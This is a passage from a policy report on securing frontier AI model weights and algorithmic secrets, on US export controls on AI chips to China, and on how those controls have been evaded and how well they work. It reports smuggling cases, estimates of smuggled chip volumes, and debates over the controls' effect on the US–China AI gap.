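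Outside assessments are mostly general. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably already taken the measures at the first two levels for protecting secrets. They think a normal company could reach the third, since defence contractors already work in a similar way. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues are more critical in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), saying that the AI field as a whole has yet to adopt "systematic, sustainable practices" for security. Some of them work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

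Neither assessment is an audit of a named company. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put audit methods among their top ten priorities. An auditor could not publish all its findings without helping attackers, but it could publish the level a company had reached and the inspection date. At present, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' own descriptions.

### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

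A limit on outgoing data does not stop ideas from leaking. A 300-word explanation of a new training method takes up about 2 kilobytes, which could be sent in 18 seconds under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Someone could also remember the method and pass it on. Many people need to know such methods to do their jobs, including the researchers who develop them, the engineers who make them run efficiently and the managers who decide what to fund.

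Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets, including six that they added for this purpose. One is looking over a researcher's shoulder on a train or in a café. Another is elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through friendly conversation, perhaps by posing as a fellow researcher at a conference. Their experts worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally give something away. Even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former staff. AI agents working inside laboratories are now a security concern too, because they can reveal information to people who should not see it.

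The main defence is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second level, the company tells only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal groups with code names and separate secrecy agreements, and software that tracks information moving between them. At the fourth, the company encrypts each group's files separately and may plant false details to identify the source of a leak. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, staff cannot work remotely or travel freely, and some might live on site.

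These measures can limit what one spy learns, but they also stop honest researchers from combining ideas, which is how many advances happen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. That seems sensible for most methods, since many lose their value within months. A company might give stronger protection to the few that would help a rival for years.

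### What security costs in money, speed and openness

RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. SL4 calls for about 100 people with the power to block products and projects. Secure buildings add to the cost. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office may not cope with the amount of data in an AI data centre. Shutting down machines to contain an intruder also wastes expensive computing time.

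Strict security would affect researchers' daily work. They often change a line of code and immediately see what happens, but the Task Force's draft bans this inside weight enclaves, where all code needs testing and approval first. The draft allows quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. RAND warns that widely used machine-learning software would probably fail an SL4 review because it relies on so many outside components. Many tools for studying how a model works internally need full access to the weights, so strict security could also slow safety research.

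As a rough calculation, suppose security slows a leading laboratory's research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. If lost months were all that mattered, the security would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, because $1.2/6 = 0.2$. That is a high threshold for an ordinary chatbot. The delay is much easier to justify for a model that could help a thief break into hospitals and power stations, where the damage would go far beyond a lost lead. Companies should therefore reserve the strictest measures for their most dangerous models.

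Secrecy also burdens staff. At level 4 for secrets, the company reviews what employees publish or post on social media, and employees must report personal relationships. People who cannot discuss their work with colleagues are less likely to catch each other's mistakes or notice when their employer neglects safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, and this protection becomes more important as the other rules tighten.

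### Who should pay, and who should decide?

A company has good commercial reasons to protect itself from criminals and dishonest employees. It has less reason to spend heavily on defending against foreign governments, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues therefore favour public money for protection that no single company could justify commercially. Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's scale, makes a similar case for a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

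Some kinds of help can come only from a government. Thiergart and colleagues point out that only the US government and its contractors can use the strongest approved encryption devices and a programme that certifies trustworthy chip factories. Intelligence agencies may also know before a laboratory does that a foreign service is targeting it. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recommends that they share such warnings through classified briefings. It also recommends voluntary security guidelines, an industry centre for exchanging information and a lead federal agency for AI security.

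There are reasons to be careful about government help. Public money would go to some of the best-funded companies in the world, and many of the people who recommend the spending work in AI security. A government is not necessarily better than a company at keeping secrets, since RAND's own list of severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies. Officials who vet a laboratory's staff would also gain influence over whom it hires, even without restrictions on foreign employees.

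A fair division of costs would have developers pay for security up to SL3 in RAND's framework. The government could share the cost of higher levels for models that its own testers found dangerous in the wrong hands, and require an independent audit in return. A developer's head of security needs the power to stop a project, because a manager facing a launch date will usually want to go ahead. A public agency should decide which models need which level, since RAND's framework doesn't specify this and a company deciding alone would be tempted to choose a cheaper level than the public would want.

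Secure buildings, new chip features and vetting systems take years to prepare, so somebody has to pay for them before anyone knows whether a model will need SL5. A company in a close race is unlikely to spend heavily on protection it may never use, which strengthens the case for public money.

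## How do export controls on AI chips work?

Governments can control chips more easily than any other part of AI development, because few companies make them and a rival cannot copy them as it could a stolen file. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A country cut off from these firms would need many years to replace them.

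Many of the chips sold to other countries never pass through the United States. The US government can control them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can still need a US licence.

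### How the rules measure a chip

BIS compares chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{TOPS} \times b$$

TOPS is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by $b$ corrects for this. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

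The main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2022. A second measure, performance density, was added in 2023 and is the TPP divided by the area of the chip.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
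| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |

Neither measure includes memory speed. When a model answers users, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it fetches data about 20 percent faster, so it runs models much better than one would expect from its TPP.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 in AI work but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The lower rate slows down training on many chips at once, though good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model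 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about exchanging data, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. BIS described the new rules as reinforcing the 2022 controls on buying and making chips "critical for military advantage". Under the new thresholds, which still apply, a data-centre chip is controlled if it meets any of these conditions:

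- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

The density conditions stop a buyer from getting the same computing power by combining many small, efficient chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800.

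Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the second condition's minimum, and its density of 2.9 is too low to meet the third. A precise threshold lets chip designers aim just below it. BIS could use a vaguer standard, but then exporters would not know what they could lawfully sell.

### Three tiers of countries

Buyers in third countries could also get around the controls on China by passing chips on to Chinese buyers. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

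| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel and Saudi Arabia | A national quota, with extra allowances for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Almost no sales |

The standard quota for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. American cloud companies could get approval to build outside the quotas in Tier 2 countries, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

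Chip companies and several partner countries protested the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), companies could not tell which parts of the rule still applied during the eighteen months in between, because it had also restated older BIS guidance.

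### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The government used an is-informed letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

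The administration said in July that it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. China then restricted imports of the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped eight months earlier. In January 2026 BIS said it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits allow the H200 but exclude Blackwell, the next generation.

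The exporter must show that sales to China will not leave American buyers short, and the volume of a given chip it sends to China may not exceed half of what it sells in the United States. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to block prohibited users. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, so chips made in Taiwan enter the country first and incur a 25 percent import tariff. Collecting the government's share through an import tariff avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

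Few H200s have gone to China on these terms. The researcher Erich Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026 (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

### Controls on making chips

China could get around the chip controls by making its own chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to make them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. Since October 2022, US rules have also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. In December 2024, BIS restricted more kinds of equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and extended its controls over machines made outside the United States,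 according to the law firm Covington (2024). These controls may matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because a smuggled chip is useful for a few years, while a good factory can keep producing better ones.

A Chinese company can also get a foreign factory to make chips to its own design by hiding who they are for. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for years. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't. The November 2026 rule reduced the kinds of evidence they can rely on.

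### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The chips stayed where they were, and the customer sent in data and received results. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS began to investigate the practice in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

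The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking. The rule does not treat renting out remote access to chips as an export.

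"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s that is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

Developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run but high enough to exclude small renters. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several linked sites.

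The duty also applies to data centres that already have their chips. An operator that takes on Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, and one that was already serving them has until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user. But customers can switch the same chips to training language models, and BIS will have to rely largely on operators to notice.

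The same rule also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Nvidia had already set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business (Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has since relayed reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*).

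The rule leaves a large gap because chips that stay in the United States are never exported. A Chinese company can use chips in an American data centre from abroad without anyone needing a chip export licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use American data centres under both Biden and Trump. A government worried about what Chinese companies do with the chips has little reason to treat a data centre in Virginia differently from one in Malaysia, though it can at least inspect the one in Virginia.

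### What needs a licence today

The table shows how the rules applied in early December 2026 to chips above the thresholds and to servers that contain them. "Chinese company" includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rules treat other arms-embargoed countries and Macau the same way.

| Transaction | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Selling H200s to a buyer in China | Yes; BIS decides case by case |
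| Selling Blackwell chips to a buyer in China | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |
| Selling to a Chinese company's branch in Germany | Yes |
| Selling to a buyer in Saudi Arabia, Vietnam or most other countries on the 2023 list | Yes |
| Selling to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November |
| Selling to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the sale and Chinese customers stay under 12 million TPP |
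| Selling to a German company for its own use in Germany | No |
| Selling to a data centre anywhere abroad that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, unless the use is a commercial recommender system |
| Renting chips in a US data centre to a Chinese company | No |

A chip below the thresholds can still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans a forbidden use, such as building weapons.

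### How smuggled chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Grunewald finds that most of the alleged smuggling cases involve a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business could need. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. According to Epoch AI, they charge up to twice the original price.

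The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia, reportedly a firm in Bangkok. They alleged that this company had no room for so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. In the indictment, prosecutors trace $510 million worth of the servers to China.

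A company called Hao Global made a plea deal over chips that included 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Chinese financing documents reportedly show that Moonshot rented banned servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

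Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips. US officials suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips at other warehouses, but it did not publish a count.

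### How many chips?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China averages the distributions from two methods. The first adds up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false claims and unnoticed smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gives 700,000.

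Both methods depend on guesses about how much diversion remains hidden. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 percent has been discovered, and uses research on tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose a middle value of about 25 percent. Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so if Nvidia really did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the documented amount drops from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 170,000.

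Other estimates overlap with this one but are not independent of it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, and Epoch took parts of its dealer model from the CNAS study.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries' trade figures often disagree, and this category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But Nanos and colleagues found that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. They believe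 restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, though much of the data behind that figure is private.

There is strong evidence that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but much weaker evidence on whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

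### Checking where a chip is

BIS finds smugglers through tips, trade records, intelligence and visits to foreign buyers. It has a small enforcement staff and relies heavily on companies' own compliance programmes, which Fortune (2026) says were meant to be a "cure-all". Many lawmakers therefore want chips that can report their location.

The most promising method times a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes time $t$ puts an upper limit on the chip's distance $d$:

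$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so it is hard to pass off a chip in China as one in Malaysia without extracting its key.

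Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, compared timed signals with GPS, video calls, inventory software, physical visits and sending chips in for inspection. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, described the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Only timed signals and physical visits met all of the researchers' standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

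An inspector still has to visit, because a slow reply to a timed signal may only mean a bad connection, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline. The method also does nothing about rented computing, since a chip in Malaysia will pass the test no matter who is using it. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it.

### The bills in Congress

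The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism, and "periodic" visits to the buyer would qualify. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, and that a year is too long to wait (Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The first objection is a good one, and the department could meet it with unannounced visits.

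Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS policy is already to refuse these sales, but the H20 and H200 decisions show how quickly a president can change that policy. A ban in law would stay in force through a trade negotiation. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing under the export control statute.

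Supporters want to pass chip measures as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, endorsed a group of them on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the bill, which would tighten limits on China's access to AI chips. Three chip measures had gained support after revelations about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House was due to vote as early as that week, and the bill would then need Senate approval and the president's signature.

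## Have chip controls preserved the American lead?

Nobody can directly measure how much the controls have slowed China, because we can't observe how it would have done without them. Chinese companies with few chips may be limited by the controls or by a lack of money. If their models are catching up with American ones, the controls may have failed, or the models might be catching up even faster without them.

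The answer also depends on what the controls were for. In September 2022, a month before the first broad chip rules, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The controls could fall well short of that goal and still gain the United States some time.

### How short of chips is China?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States accounts for 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 and China for 10 percent, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's older count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. That count is less reliable because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's computing power.

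Individual data centres differ in computing power as much as the national totals do. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now.

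Some of this difference has nothing to do with export controls. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would own fewer chips than their American rivals even if they could buy them freely.

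The best evidence that the controls also matter is that Chinese buyers pay smugglers up to double the normal price for chips, which a company short only of money would not do. Electricity is not the obstacle either, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. TIME describes the lack of chips as the bottleneck for China's AI development.

Chinese executives have described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. A company in that position can still train a good model, but it can test fewer ideas for the next one. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper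 on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it.

Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product or win government support. Not all of them complained of one: Tencent's president told investors in May 2025 that the company had a strong stockpile of chips. But Liang and Lin spoke against their companies' commercial interest, since customers do not like to hear that a supplier is short of capacity.

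### Huawei against Nvidia

China's own chips could make the controls pointless if they were good and plentiful enough. Huawei is the leading Chinese chip designer, and Epoch AI has estimated the company's output for 2026.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

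Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent if all of Epoch's errors understate Huawei's share. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the difference in practice is probably larger than these theoretical figures.

Epoch reached its estimate by adding up the high-bandwidth memory Huawei could get from each source, because that memory is the main limit on production. About a third of the 1.5 million chips, or 510,000, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

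SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* sounds much more optimistic about China, calculating that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The two estimates are compatible because processors are of limited use without fast memory beside them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes even more chips than Epoch does, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is growing faster.

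Chinese factories were behind before the controls began, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap. Huawei's chip designs suggest that the controls explain some of it. Its 2025 chip, the 910C, held two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, which cannot buy the best lithography machines. Huawei shrank the two pieces to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because SMIC's process produces more defects and a larger piece is more likely to contain one.

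Huawei is still doing well as a business. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chan reports that Chinese chips took nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. The controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win from Nvidia, and it can spend the revenue on developing better chips.

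### What delayed Z.ai and Moonshot?

The most direct evidence of a delay comes from people inside the Chinese industry. Reuters spoke to several of them in November 2026, and its report appears in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The people interviewed attribute most of the delay so far to OpenAI and Anthropic making their models harder to distil, rather than to the chip controls.

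| What the sources described | Has it happened? | Cause they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Yes | Partly defences against distillation |
| Moonshot's work slowed down | Yes | Defences against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | Not yet | The new rule on chips rented abroad |
| Moonshot's major releases come every 12 months or more, up from six | Only if it loses all overseas compute | Loss of chips rented abroad |

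The rule on rented chips came too late to have caused much of the delay to a model due in November. One source called the distillation defences only part of the reason, so older chip controls may have contributed, but nobody quoted in the report says they did.

Moonshot trains its models on chips it rents abroad. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, is forecast to arrive around the middle of 2027 if the company loses access to all of these chips.

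A slower rhythm widens the gap even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company's model is $L$ months behind on the day it comes out, and the company releases one every $T$ months. Because the gap grows daily between releases, it averages:

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

If $L$ is two months, the average gap is five months with two releases a year and eight months with one. China's overall gap would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months.

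Moonshot may keep access to some of the data centres it already uses if BIS licenses them. It is also looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. In November it also released GLM-5.4, a stopgap model with 750 billion parameters (weights). Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

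### What $5.6 million paid for

The case against the controls became popular in January 2025, when investors noticed how little DeepSeek said it had spent on V3. DeepSeek's technical report gives the arithmetic. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 cost $2 an hour:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

That is about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. The report discloses that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which would be about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

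It is misleading to compare the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek V3's training run with an American company's whole budget. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Amodei favours chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, but he is right to compare single training runs.

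Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as evidence that better algorithms are making chips a weaker chokepoint. DeepSeek's V3 model is weak support for this, because the company trained it on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Good engineers achieved a lot with a moderate number of these chips, but that doesn't show what they could do without good chips.

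### The case that denial backfires

Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former intelligence budget official, make the broadest case against the controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Lawfare, 2026). They argue that the American lead narrowed during three years of ever tighter rules. They think the rules may have caused this by forcing China to build cheap, open and self-sufficient technology and give it away. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They add that no export control covers the industries where China leads, such as batteries, power generation and rare earth refining.

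The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed on common tests. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But scores bunch together as models approach full marks, and the earlier and later figures may come from different tests. The change is smaller when measured in time. TIME reports that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months. OpenRouter's figures measure popularity, which depends heavily on price.

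A gap also tends to narrow when a follower copies ideas that the leader has already shown to work. Only very strong controls would reverse that. Blaming the controls for the narrowing requires evidence that Chinese companies did something they would not have done without them.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, around major American policy events. They counted how often developers copied, or "forked", projects related to language models. Around these events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute,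 such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

The American figures help rule out causes that affected both countries equally, but not Chinese events at about the same time, such as the release of a popular new model from DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations. Forks are also weak evidence that anyone built a better model, because making one is free. The shift in research fits better with what Chan told Congress, that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". They have built models that use only part of their network for each word, and models that store each weight in four bits.

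Even if scarcity pushed Chinese researchers to invent these methods, the scarcity did not necessarily help China overall. Once it is public, a method that halves the compute needed for a task lets everyone do twice as much with their chips, and American companies have far more chips. Chinese companies gain on their rivals only if they keep a method secret or adopt it sooner.

### Why would Beijing turn down better chips?

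When the United States allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it outperformed any Chinese chip they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI, since a country doing so would take the better chip.

The inference about the government is reasonable, but Chinese laboratories may see things differently. Moonshot has been looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, which it would be unlikely to do if it had enough. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in AI models now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. It could do so partly because Chinese companies were still able to rent and smuggle chips.

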